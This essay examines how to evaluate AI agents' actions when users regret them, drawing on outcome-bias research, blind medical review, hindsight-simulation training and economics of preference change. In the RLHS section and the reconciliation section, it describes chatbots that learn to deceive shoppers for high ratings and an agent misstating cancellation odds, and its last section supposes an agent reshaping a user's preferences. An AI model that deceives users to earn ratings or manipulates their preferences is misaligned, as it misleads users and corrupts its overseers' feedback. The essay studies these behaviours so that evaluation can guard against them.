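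Suppose one trip in ten has a clash in the calendar, and those trips fall through 60% of the time. The other nine in ten fall through about 4% of the time, so the overall chance is still 10%. An agent that never looks will buy the cheap ticket every time, at a cost of 180 euros. An agent that looks can switch to the refundable ticket when it sees a clash, with the user's approval, and pay 104 euros on average for those trips. Its average cost over all trips is

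0.1 × 104 + 0.9 × 180 = 172.40 euros.

Checking the calendar therefore saves 7.60 euros per booking on average. Opening a linked calendar costs almost nothing, so the agent should have checked it. If only one trip in a thousand had such a clash, checking would save less than 8 cents per booking, and skipping it would be easier to defend.

The same calculation shows when the agent should ask the user first. Most people would probably answer a ten-second question to save 7.60 euros, but not to save 8 cents. Asking first matters less if the user can undo the action. If the airline gave full refunds for 24 hours, the agent could book first and ask afterwards.

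The figures in such a calculation will often be guesses, but the evaluator can still apply the same standard to bookings that went well and bookings that went badly. If nobody would criticise an agent for skipping a check before a successful trip, it's hard to call skipping it a flaw when the trip goes badly.

### When the user gave permission but still wanted a check

Permission is harder to judge when the user's instruction covers the action but the user expected the agent to pause. In the July 2026 study of 20 students using OpenClaw, Pochampally and colleagues found that 18 wanted to preview the email before the agent sent it. Even the student who had told the agent to send it thought a person should have reviewed it first: "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

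The agent passes the question about permission, because this student had asked for the email to be sent. It arguably fails the last question in the audit, because it should have shown the student the draft first. An email to a professor can't be unsent, and checking would have taken seconds. That argument would fail if the student had said "send it without showing me", and it would be weaker for a routine message, such as confirming an appointment.

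How much the students wanted the agent to ask first depended on the task. Their ratings averaged 4.65 out of 5 for the email but only 2.40 for a task in which the agent worked out which version of an assignment to submit. The researchers had classed the assignment task as higher-stakes, but the agent only named the file and left the student to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students wanted to approve the email because it was irreversible and another person would see it.

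The study can't show which of those two features mattered, because the tasks differed in several ways. All the students did the tasks in the same order, with a single agent that didn't offer previews. The email went to a test account, and the students might have objected more strongly if a real professor had received it.

In another task, eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file. A user can delete an unwanted file, so asking permission for each one would probably be excessive, but the agent should have mentioned it. They most often called for better previews (15 of 20), followed by stronger confirmation prompts and better security guarantees (13 each).

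Delegation regret doesn't prove that an agent lacked permission. The evaluator should first read what the user authorised, then decide whether the action was serious and irreversible enough to need a second check. If it wasn't, the user's wish for a check is still worth recording as a preference for next time.

### How knowing the outcome distorts a review

An evaluator can often tell whether the AI had permission by reading the instruction. Deciding whether it made a sound choice or searched thoroughly enough takes more judgment, and outcome bias affects such judgments even when the evaluator has all the facts.

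Baron and Hershey tried to rule out the possibility that people think the decision maker knew something more. They told 40 students about choices between prizes in which a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble, so there was nothing more to know. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated the decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A user's opinion of an agent may likewise depend on how the option it rejected would have turned out.

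The bias also affects whom people trust. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students imagined a classmate choosing which of two decks to draw a card from, with money at stake for both students. Of the 56 who read that the classmate won both times, 18 became more willing to let the classmate decide again and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read that the classmate lost both times, five became more willing and 20 became less willing. An agent that makes sound choices could lose its users' trust in the same way after two unlucky bookings.

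The replication by Aiyer and colleagues suggests that people judge a decision with a bad outcome more harshly when it was made for someone else. The researchers used Baron and Hershey's case of the man with chest pain and the same scale from −3 to 3, but each of the 692 participants read only one version. Overall, participants rated the decision to operate at 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. After a success, ratings did not differ reliably between the physician's decision and the patient's. After a failure, participants rated the physician's decision at 0.45 and the patient's own at 0.90. An AI agent, like the physician, decides for someone else, so users may judge its unlucky choices more harshly than they would judge their own.

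Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome probably won't solve the problem. Only 44 of Aiyer and colleagues' participants said outcomes should not count, and even they rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether they ought to consider outcomes. Four said they had not done so, but all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

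Professional reviewers also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where an anesthetic had harmed a patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when they made the injury permanent and rose by 28 points when they made it temporary. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent.

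Some of this could be reasonable inference, because a short case summary leaves out much of what the doctor knew, and a worse injury might be a sign of worse care. But every patient in the study had been harmed, and whether an injury heals often depends more on luck than on how carefully the anesthesiologist worked. A shift of about 30 points seems too large for such weak evidence.

A more recent experiment suggests why the bias is hard to spot. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* describes how 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored the trainees' decisions in six written cases, where only the last sentence revealed how the patient fared. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where 5 or less meant insufficient performance. Yet most of the supervisors' comments were about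 how the trainee had reached the decision. Someone reading "should have considered other diagnoses" could not tell that the same supervisor might not have objected if the patient had recovered.

### Blind review

If reviewers can't ignore an outcome, the obvious remedy is to withhold it from them. For diagnostic mistakes, PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, recommends having an independent panel assess the process of care in a structured way, without knowing what happened to the patient.

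A Norwegian study of breech births, *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, shows how this can work. Two obstetricians from other hospitals reviewed deliveries in which the baby had died and comparison deliveries, without knowing which were which. They received the mother's history, a detailed account of the birth and the heart monitor traces, but nothing about the newborn's condition. For each delivery, they noted any departures from the national guidelines and judged whether the care was suboptimal.

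For an AI agent, the evaluator could give reviewers the user's instruction, priorities and permissions, along with the agent's log up to the moment it paid. The evaluator should leave out the complaint and everything else that happened after the payment. Reviewers would then answer the four audit questions on a standard form.

The evaluator also needs to mix in bookings that nobody complained about. Otherwise reviewers will assume that every file ended badly, and hiding the outcome will achieve little. The extra files also show how often reviewers find fault with ordinary bookings. If they find flaws in 30% of the bookings that drew complaints and 28% of the others, a complaint is weak evidence that the agent's work was flawed.

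### What blinding cannot remove

Someone has to prepare the files, and that person may know the outcome. In the Norwegian study, the first author wrote the summaries and knew which babies had died. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* warns that in medical trials, a researcher who knows what the assessors don't may overstate or understate parts of the summary, which biases the assessors without their knowing it. This problem is easier to avoid with an agent's log, because a program can cut the log off at the payment without anyone rewriting it.

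Small details can also reveal information meant to be hidden from reviewers. *Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee for cause of death assignment* analysed 1,099 reviews from a trial of prostate cancer screening, where reviewers weren't supposed to know which men were in the screening group. At first, reviewers guessed "screening group" for 21% of the men who were in it and 2% of those who weren't, partly because of clues such as the order of tests. After the researchers tightened the rules for writing summaries, those figures were 9% and 6%. Reviewers still made a guess about more than half of the men, but their guesses were little better than chance.

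An evaluator could also test the blinding by asking reviewers to guess how each booking turned out. The blinding may have failed if reviewers guess better than the odds in the file would allow, such as by picking out which of the 10% risks came true. A correct guess alone isn't enough to show this, because a reviewer who sees a 60% chance of cancellation in the file should expect the trip to fall through.

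A harder problem is that reviewers can judge only what is in the file, so blind review can miss real flaws, particularly failures to look for information. If the user's inbox contained a message about moving the meeting and the agent never opened it, the file might not mention the message. An evaluator who knew the outcome would know to check the inbox.

It makes sense to review each case twice. Reviewers first give their verdict without knowing the outcome, and nobody may change that verdict afterwards. Then they learn what happened and look for information the agent could have found. If they find some, such as the message in the inbox, they judge how worthwhile a search would have been at the time, as with the calendar.

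Knowing the outcome can bias reviewers at this stage, so they shouldn't use it to reconsider anything that was already in the file. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* notes that having more information may make hindsight bias worse, because clinicians may search it for signs of the bad outcome. Agents' logs can be very long, so a determined reviewer will nearly always find something that looks like a warning. Searching the logs of some successful bookings just as thoroughly would show how common such "warnings" are.

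### The case for hindsight

Some researchers think that people should see outcomes before they judge an AI. They are concerned about *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers or choose between them, and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. People usually give this feedback straight after a conversation, when they can only predict how well the advice will work out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the model can then earn good ratings by making users too optimistic.

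Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Following Liang and colleagues, we can score buying the right television at the lowest price as 1, buying one without 8K as −1 and buying nothing as 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one of the three has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure this is true, they expect a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest chatbot would lead them to buy nothing and score 0. A rating given on the spot therefore favours the lie. Once the television arrives without 8K, the lie scores −1, which is worse than the 0 for honesty.

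Liang and colleagues call the shopper's expectation the *foresight value* and propose using a *hindsight value* instead. Both are averages of how well things would go for the user. The foresight value uses the user's beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot can influence. The hindsight value replaces those beliefs with a separate prediction of what will happen that is outside the chatbot's influence.

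Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and some could be harmful. The researchers therefore developed *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. After the user decides what to do, an AI model simulates the result, such as whether the television has 8K, and an evaluator sees the simulated result before giving feedback. The simulation may be wrong, but misleading the user won't get the chatbot better feedback as long as the simulator doesn't rely on what the chatbot said.

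They also prove that longer hindsight gives a better comparison between two ways of behaving. If the evaluator sees *N* steps into the future, the estimated difference in value is wrong by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ).

Here *r*max and *r*min are the best and worst possible results in one step, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. If γ is 0.9 and results range from 0 to 1, the maximum error is 9 with no steps of hindsight and about 0.05 with 50 steps. The proof is about how well things turn out for the user, so it doesn't show that hindsight helps anyone judge whether a single choice was sensible at the time.

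In the main experiments, AI models played both the shoppers and the evaluators. Llama-2-7B, a small language model, reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 when trained on immediate feedback, but its real value to shoppers was −0.71. Training on simulated hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised real value to 0.18. Real value was still positive, at 0.12, when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

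Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a chatbot on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three products whose features they couldn't see. They decided whether to buy one and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

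| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal, so an evaluator who looked only at them would have missed that one chatbot's customers later regretted their purchases almost three times as often.

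### What the shopping study leaves out

The regret in this study is unusually easy to interpret. The researchers assigned fixed requirements, so nobody could change their mind about wanting 8K. The chatbot could see product data that the shoppers couldn't, so it already had the facts they later learned. If its data didn't specify a feature, an honest chatbot could say so. So if a shopper returned a television because it lacked 8K, the chatbot had probably misled them.

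The users in versions A and B would also return their tickets if they could, but their agents did nothing wrong. The study therefore shows that hindsight can reveal bad advice when the regret has no other cause, but not that regret usually means the advice was bad.

Users can also fail to recognize bad advice in hindsight. Liang and colleagues describe a simulated shopper who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot, which had been trained on simulated hindsight, said that only the 950-dollar model qualified, although its data showed that a 770-dollar one did too. The shopper bought the expensive model. Learning later that its racks were adjustable would have made the choice seem right, and the shopper might never have learned of the wasted 180 dollars. A reviewer with the chatbot's data would have spotted the error.

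### Reconciling the two positions

Baron and Hershey want evaluators to disregard outcomes, while Liang and colleagues want people to see outcomes before judging. These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because they make different assumptions about what the person judging knows. Baron and Hershey's participants knew everything the decision maker knew, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the decision. Liang and colleagues' shoppers knew much less than the chatbot and had to rely on what it told them.

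Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful as evidence when the decision maker has a motive to deceive the judge. Training a chatbot to earn high ratings creates such a motive. A user who can't see the agent's information is therefore right to become suspicious after a bad result. But an evaluator who has the full log can check directly whether the agent told the truth. Suppose an agent gets approval for the non-refundable ticket by saying "this trip looks certain" when its own estimate of cancellation is 60%. The evaluator can see the deception in the log even if the user travels and never complains.

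One cancelled trip is weak evidence of an agent's judgment, but over many bookings the luck mostly averages out. With a 10% chance of cancellation, 1,000 non-refundable tickets cost 180,000 euros, while 1,000 refundable ones cost about 234,000. Training an agent on total costs would therefore teach it to buy the non-refundable ticket, which the audit also recommends.

Training the agent to minimise regret might teach it to buy refundable tickets instead. About 100 of the users with cheap tickets would lose their fare, and many of them would regret the purchase. If every user had a refundable ticket, 900 would pay 80 euros more than necessary, but most would probably never think about it. The agent would learn to spend an extra 54,000 euros to keep about 100 people from being upset. Some users might want to pay more to avoid that risk, but an agent shouldn't assume this about someone who asked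 for a cheap flight.

Simulation might help avoid this problem. A developer could show the evaluator ten possible futures for the same booking instead of one outcome. The trip would be cancelled in one and go ahead in the other nine, and each would include the cost of both tickets. The evaluator would then judge the agent's choice by realistic odds instead of by the agent's promises or one piece of bad luck. Liang and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if the simulator's odds were about right.

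## Telling a change of preferences from a change of information

A user may regret an agent's action even if the agent passes this audit. Its developers then need to know whether the user's preferences have changed or the user has only learned something, because the agent should stop offering flights to the user in version B but not to the one in version A. A reversed choice, such as saying yes to a ticket in March and no in April, is the most obvious evidence of changed preferences, but people can also reverse their choices without any change in what they care about. Economists have worked out when it is possible to tell the difference.

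### Fruit next week, chocolate today

For *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose either fruit or an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar or crisps, for delivery a week later. When the researchers came back, they denied knowing what anyone had picked and let everyone choose again. In advance, 99 people chose fruit, but on the day only about 34 did. About 70 switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack, and about five switched the other way.

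Hunger explains some of the switching away from fruit. The researchers approached people either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and hungry people chose less fruit. But people also switched when they were about equally hungry both times. Among the 50 who chose after lunch both times, the number choosing fruit fell from 37 to about 15. Read and van Leeuwen argue that these people could have predicted what they would want by noticing what they already wanted. They conclude that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate.

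In their example, a healthy snack brings 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, while an unhealthy one brings 100 at once and 100 later. Someone who counts later benefits at half their value will prefer the unhealthy snack on the day, by 150 to 125. A week ahead, all the benefits lie in the future and count for half, so the same person prefers the healthy snack, by 112.5 to 100. This person could plan to eat fruit but end up eating chocolate every week for years. Economists call this pattern *time inconsistency*.

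### How a sensible plan can lead to a reversal

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that such reversals don't prove time inconsistency. In the working-paper version (2021), they imagine people who feel overfull on 20% of days and crave something healthy. On those days, fruit is worth 5 points more to them than chocolate. On the other 80% of days, chocolate is worth 1 point more than fruit. Someone who doesn't know which kind of day is coming should choose fruit, because its average advantage is

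0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points.

On the day, four out of five of these people will switch to chocolate, although they planned sensibly and nothing about them has changed.

To match the snack study, suppose that 38% of people don't know in advance how they will feel and 62% do. The 38% all choose fruit, as do a fifth of the 62%, which makes about 50%. On the day, a fifth of everyone wants fruit. About 30% of people have switched from fruit to chocolate, and nobody has switched the other way. (The working paper gives 38% for the switchers, but a fifth of the uncertain people still want fruit on the day.)

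An evaluator who counted reversals would likewise report that 90% of the people who bought the 15-euro cancellation insurance had changed their preferences, when they had only learned that their trip was going ahead.

This explanation works only if the rare craving is strong enough. If it occurs on a share *q* of days, and chocolate is worth 1 point more on all the others, fruit is the better plan only if the craving is worth more than (1 − *q*)/*q* points. That is 4 points when *q* is 20%, but 99 when *q* is 1%. A craving could plausibly be four times as strong as an everyday preference, but not 99 times. We can't learn from the snack study how strong the cravings were, because a choice between two snacks shows only which one somebody prefers.

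People in these studies mostly switch towards immediate pleasure, and Strack and Taubinsky accept that this is probably not a coincidence. The after-lunch group makes it hard to believe that cravings explain all of the switching. Some of the switchers were probably time inconsistent, but the study can't show how many.

### What would rule out new information

Strack and Taubinsky's main theorem identifies when people's choices rule out sensible planning as an explanation. It applies when the options lie along a line, such as the share of a task to do this week. On the day, each person must have one favourite point on the line and like options less the further they are from it on either side. The researcher must also know how people ranked all the options in advance. Under these conditions, the choices contradict sensible planning only if people ranked some pair of options one way in advance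 and *always* rank that pair the other way on the day.

"Always" is a very strict requirement. Suppose someone plans to do half of a task in a given week. If they usually do less than half when the week comes, their choices are still compatible with sensible planning, since the week may have turned out busy. That explanation would fail only if they did less every time, however the week turned out. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of this kind that has found such a pattern.

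Two options always lie along a line, so the theorem covers the choice between fruit and chocolate. If the researcher knows only part of the advance ranking, a contradiction can also involve a chain of several options. If the options don't lie along a line, other contradictions are possible, but Strack and Taubinsky don't think these make sensible planning much easier to reject.

An evaluator can conclude less from users' regret than the theorem suggests. The theorem's "sensible planning" means that people know the odds in advance and choose whatever is best on average. An agent's users may not know the odds, and the same surprise can reach all of them at once. If an airline announces a strike, every user may regret their ticket without any change in preferences. So even if every user reverses their judgment, that doesn't prove their preferences changed.

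### One set of choices, many estimates

Researchers often use a number called β (beta) to measure how strongly people favour the present. A person multiplies every cost and benefit that isn't immediate by β, which was 0.5 in the example with 25 and 200 units. A β of 1 means the person gives the present no special weight, and a β above 1 means they give extra weight to the future.

Strack and Taubinsky imagine an experiment in which people divide a task between two periods, say two weeks. People plan in advance to do half the work each week. When the first week arrives, they do 45% of the work on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. A real experiment produced similar figures. People may be putting off the work because it is unpleasant right now, or they may have discovered that the first week is busier than the second.

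To estimate β, an analyst has to assume something about when people learn how hard each week will be. If the cost of effort rises with the cube of the amount of work, the formulas in the working paper reduce to roughly

β = e^(−0.4 + 0.5*k*),

where *k* depends only on the assumption about information. The table gives the results.

| What the analyst assumes | *k* | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| The two weeks are unrelated, and people learn about both when the first one starts | 0 | 0.67 |
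| People already know about the first week, and learn about the second when the first one starts | 1 | 1.11 |
| People already know about the second week, and learn about the first when it starts | −1 | 0.41 |
| People learn about the first week when it starts, and a hard first week predicts an even harder second one | 5 | 8.17 |
| People learn about the first week when it starts, and a hard first week predicts a milder difficulty in the second | −3 | 0.15 |

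Every row fits the choices perfectly. An estimate of 0.15 means people hardly care about next week, while 8.17 means they care about it about eight times as much as this week. The highest estimate assumes, oddly, that difficulties grow over time. Without that row, the estimates run from 0.15 to 1.11, so the same people could be extremely impatient or slightly too concerned with the future. With a cost curve that rises less steeply, the whole range shrinks to between 0.56 and 1.53.

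An evaluator who infers a user's preferences from their bookings can struggle to tell whether the user's preferences or information changed. If a user starts paying for refundable tickets, they may have come to hate losing money, or they may have learned that their trips often fall through. With a record of what the user knew at each booking, the evaluator can rely more on evidence and less on assumptions.

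### Pricing out

Strack and Taubinsky also show how to solve the problem, by asking people to put a price on their preference. In their example, someone says a week ahead that they would give up at most 1 dollar to get fruit instead of chocolate. On the day, there is an 80% chance that they would give up 1 dollar to get chocolate, and a 20% chance that they would give up 5 dollars to get fruit. Their average value for fruit on the day is therefore

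0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.20 dollars.

If they had planned sensibly, they would have offered 20 cents in advance. They offered a dollar, so chocolate became more attractive as the moment approached, by more than changes in appetite can explain. This inference works because news raises an option's value on some days and lowers it on others, so if people know the odds, their average valuation shouldn't change in a predictable direction.

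The method has three requirements. The value of money must add to the value of the snack without either affecting the other. A dollar must be worth the same to the person on both occasions, whatever they have learned in between. And the researcher must know how the value of money rises with the amount, which for small sums is close to proportional. It helps to have people give up money they would otherwise receive much later, since a week's news is unlikely to change what a dollar will be worth to them next year. The method is unsuitable for large sums if people's incomes may change in the meantime. Work due in a year's time could be used instead of money.

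An AI evaluator could use pricing out for small purchases that many users make. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 users how much more they would pay to fly than to take the train, once when they book and again the day before they leave. Some will name a higher price the second time and others a lower one because of news about their own trips, but the average should stay about the same. If it falls from 40 euros to 10, news about individual trips can't fully explain the drop.

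The fall still wouldn't prove a lasting change of preferences. Users may have misjudged the odds when they booked, or a storm forecast may have reached everyone at once. They may also be time inconsistent and dread an early alarm more when it is only hours away. A fall from 40 to 10 for a single user is even weaker evidence, because that user may just have had bad news. People may also name prices carelessly if nothing depends on their answers. Researchers deal with this by carrying out some of the choices, and an agent could offer a few randomly selected users a real swap at the price they named.

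### Passing temptation or lasting change

Time inconsistency differs from the change in version B. The person who plans to eat fruit and then eats chocolate has had the same mixture of wants all along and will plan to eat fruit again next week, whereas the user who has given up flying won't want to fly tomorrow or next year.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes time-consistent preferences from *time-invariant* ones. People's preferences are time consistent if they keep the same ranking of two options as the date approaches. Their preferences are time invariant if they make the same choice whenever they face the same options at the same distance in time. The snack eater's preferences are time invariant but not time consistent. In version B, the user's preferences are not time invariant.

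An evaluator can test for a lasting change of preferences by asking the user about a new occasion that is as far ahead as the original was when they agreed to it. Suppose a user accepts a 6 a.m. flight a month ahead, then wishes the night before that the agent had booked a later one. If they would accept another 6 a.m. flight for next month, their preferences probably haven't changed in any lasting way, and the agent should not change its profile of the user. If they refuse, their preferences may have changed, or they may have learned how long it takes to reach the airport at that hour, and the evaluator still has to find out which.

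Strack and Taubinsky also use "information" broadly enough to include a craving, because the person learns from it which of several foreseeable moods they are in. An evaluator would more naturally call the craving a short-lived change in what the person wants. An agent that books travel should ignore such moods, but one that orders lunch may need to ask the user again on the day.

### How often people contradict themselves

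Some users will reverse a choice even though they have learned nothing new and their preferences haven't changed. An evaluator can find out how many by repeating the question to users for whom nothing has happened since they first answered.

Studies suggest that people may often change their ratings of the same AI answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on facts about them. Three days later, ten of the participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first rated one answer much better, and fell to 59% when they had rated it slightly better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to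 a tie. Still, we might have expected more consistency, since the answers concerned their own questions and lives.

People's judgments change less when the question is more factual. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a five-point scale to score how similar two AI answers were. When they saw the same pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

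Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some inconsistent answers don't express a preference. A rater may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, or may form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The wording or layout of the question can also produce an inconsistency. In two collections of ratings of AI output, they found that the inconsistency wasn't random. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If a user never cared when a flight landed, two different answers about landing times don't amount to a change of preference, so it helps to offer "I don't mind" as an answer both times.

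*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's temporary state shifts their judgments of AI answers, much as hunger shifted people's choice of snacks. If so, an evaluator who surveys one group of users on Monday morning and another on Friday evening may mistake tiredness for a difference in preferences.

The evaluator should allow the same interval for users with uneventful bookings as for those with regrets, because real changes accumulate over time. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored a set of AI images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.54 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers think the rater had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people. This is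 one interpretation of one rater's scores, but it suggests that differences on a six-month retest may reflect changed standards as well as carelessness.

Once the evaluator knows the ordinary rate of reversal, it is tempting to subtract it. Suppose 20% of users with uneventful bookings reverse their earlier answer, compared with 50% of those who regret a purchase. The difference is 30 points, but more than 30% of the second group may have changed. Some people who really changed will give their old answer by accident, just as some who didn't change will give a new one. If accidents are equally likely in both directions, the share who really changed is

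(0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 50%.

To check this, suppose the ordinary reversal rate is 20% and half of the users changed, through either new facts or new preferences. Of the half that changed, 80% show it, which is 40% of all users. Of the other half, 20% seem to have changed, which is another 10% of all users, for a total of 50%. With an ordinary reversal rate of 32%, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, only 68% of users would seem to have changed even if all of them had.

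People's tendency to revise their plans is also not very stable. Strack and Taubinsky examined an experiment in which 80 people divided unpleasant work between two weeks, revised their plans, and then repeated the process. How much someone's revisions favoured the present in the first round barely predicted how much they did in the second, with a correlation of −0.08. Careless answering doesn't explain this, because people's plans and their revised choices matched well within each round, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. A study of food choices found correlations of 0.2 to 0.33 between two sets of revisions. Strack and Taubinsky square these figures and conclude that stable differences between people explain 4% to 11% of the variation. If each revision is a stable tendency plus unrelated chance, the correlation itself gives the share, so 20% to 33% seems more accurate. On either estimate,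 one reversal is weak evidence of a user's lasting tendencies.

### Comparing users who learned the same facts

An evaluator can estimate how much of a reversal comes from new facts by giving those facts to users who didn't experience the action. Suppose a developer finds three groups of similar users who all once chose the cheap ticket over the refundable one. One group lost a fare when their employer moved a meeting, and learned that the employer moves one meeting in three. The refundable ticket is the better choice when the chance of a move is above 31%, so this fact slightly favours it. The developer asks all three groups which ticket they would choose for their next trip. The percentages in this table are invented.

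| Group | Would still choose the cheap ticket |
|---|---|
| Nothing happened, and they learned nothing new | 90% |
| Nothing happened, but they read that their employer moves one meeting in three | 60% |
| They lost a fare and learned the same fact | 40% |

Ordinary inconsistency accounts for roughly the first 10 points of change, and the fact for the next 30. The remaining 20 points come from something about losing the fare. The loss may have made users dislike losing money more, which would be a change of preferences. Or they may have learned something the second group never read, such as how unhelpful the airline is about refunds. The developer can ask them what else they learned, add it to what the second group reads, and see whether the gap between the groups closes. The gap may also exist because people believe a fact more strongly when they have lived through it than when they have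 only read it.

The comparison fails if the groups differed from the start. A developer can randomly choose who reads about the employer, but not whose meeting moves. Economists who study disasters have the same problem.

In *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026) studied whether the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, made people less patient. People who have just lost money may choose cash now over more cash later because they need it, even if they are no less patient, so the researchers excluded households in places where the earthquake damaged buildings. Local geology carried the shaking to some towns and not to their neighbours, which let the researchers compare households that felt the earthquake with others at similar distances that didn't. Incomes moved in parallel in the two groups. Both presumably heard the same news, so the comparison comes close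 to separating the effect of experiencing an earthquake from the effect of learning about it.

A Bank of Italy survey had asked households before and after the earthquake to choose between money now and money later. Beforehand, they treated 100 euros later as worth about 92 now. Among households that felt the shaking, this figure fell by about 5.5 points relative to the rest of Italy and by about 6 relative to the nearby group. Households with savings also increased their everyday spending by about 11%, or roughly 2,100 euros a year. This increase suggests that they had really become more impatient, because people who sound impatient only because they are short of money should spend less.

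Changed beliefs could produce the same pattern. Someone who expects to die sooner has good reason to take the money now and spend it. Molnar and colleagues calculate that this would explain the whole fall in patience only if a 40-year-old had come to expect 21 more years of life instead of 42, which seems far too large a change. Households also showed no sign of buying more home insurance, as they might have if they expected another earthquake. This evidence is weaker, because Italians may count on the state to rebuild their homes.

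The result for spending is less secure than the one for stated patience. In a stricter test, the researchers reshuffled which towns counted as shaken to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. This happened about 1% of the time for stated patience, but 41% of the time for spending when the comparison was with the nearby group. The groups also differed beforehand, with university degrees more common among the heads of shaken households (18% against 7%), although their stated patience had been almost identical. Molnar and colleagues say that beliefs and preferences are hard to separate, because both affect every choice they observed.

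Their use of spending suggests a test for AI users, which is to find a second behaviour that would differ depending on which explanation is right. A user who has learned that meetings often move and one who has given up flying will both reject another non-refundable air ticket, but the first should start buying refundable air tickets and the second should start taking the train. Their next few bookings may therefore be better evidence of why they rejected the ticket than their answers to a survey.

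### Fixed scenarios and questions about priorities

A simpler design is to ask users about an imaginary trip and state all the relevant facts. For example, the agent could ask, "You have a meeting 800 kilometres away. There is a 10% chance that it will be cancelled. You can fly for 180 euros with no refund, fly for 260 euros with a full refund, or spend seven hours on a train for 200 euros with a full refund. Which would you choose?" The agent asks this when the user signs up, and again in the same words after the user regrets an action.

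News about the user's own trip shouldn't affect the answer, because it doesn't change the facts in the scenario. The user in version A should give the same answer both times, and the user in version B should switch to the train. The developer can also vary the train's price to measure how much more the user would now pay to avoid flying. Because the question is repeated, the evaluator needs to know how often users with uneventful bookings change their answers.

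Users may not accept the facts as given. Someone whose meeting has just moved may read that the chance of cancellation is 10% but assume it is closer to half. The evaluator can ask afterwards what chance they had in mind, and give less weight to their answer to the scenario if it was far from 10%. Using several scenarios with different chances also helps. If a user now avoids the non-refundable ticket even when the trip is certain to go ahead, they may doubt the stated odds. If they also avoid the refundable flight, where they wouldn't lose the fare if the trip were cancelled, their feelings about flying have probably changed.

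The evaluator can also leave out the facts and ask only about priorities, but many apparent priorities depend on beliefs. The user who rated the importance of a refund at 3 before losing a fare and 8 afterwards may care no more about money than before, but may now think their trips are more likely to be cancelled. A refund is a means of avoiding a loss, so its importance depends on how likely the loss is. It is better to ask about things people want for their own sake: "If both were certain to run on time, how much more would you pay for a two-hour flight than for a seven-hour train journey?"

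Asking about priorities and beliefs separately can also help with the harder form of version B, in which an article about emissions led the user to give up flying. The evaluator can ask how much the user would pay to prevent a tonne of emissions, and how much they think the flight emits. If the first answer hasn't changed since before the booking and the second has tripled, the user has learned something about flying and cares about the climate as much as before. The agent should then expect the user to reconsider other things that cause emissions, and perhaps to fly again if an airline finds a cleaner fuel.

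## When the AI changed the preferences by which it is judged

Suppose the user who gave up flying after reading about emissions got the article from the agent, which then sent more like it for a month. The booking may have been sound when the agent made it, but the agent also helped change the preferences that made the ticket a waste of 180 euros. The evaluator therefore can't excuse the agent just because the user's preferences changed, and has to judge its attempts to persuade the user as well as the booking.

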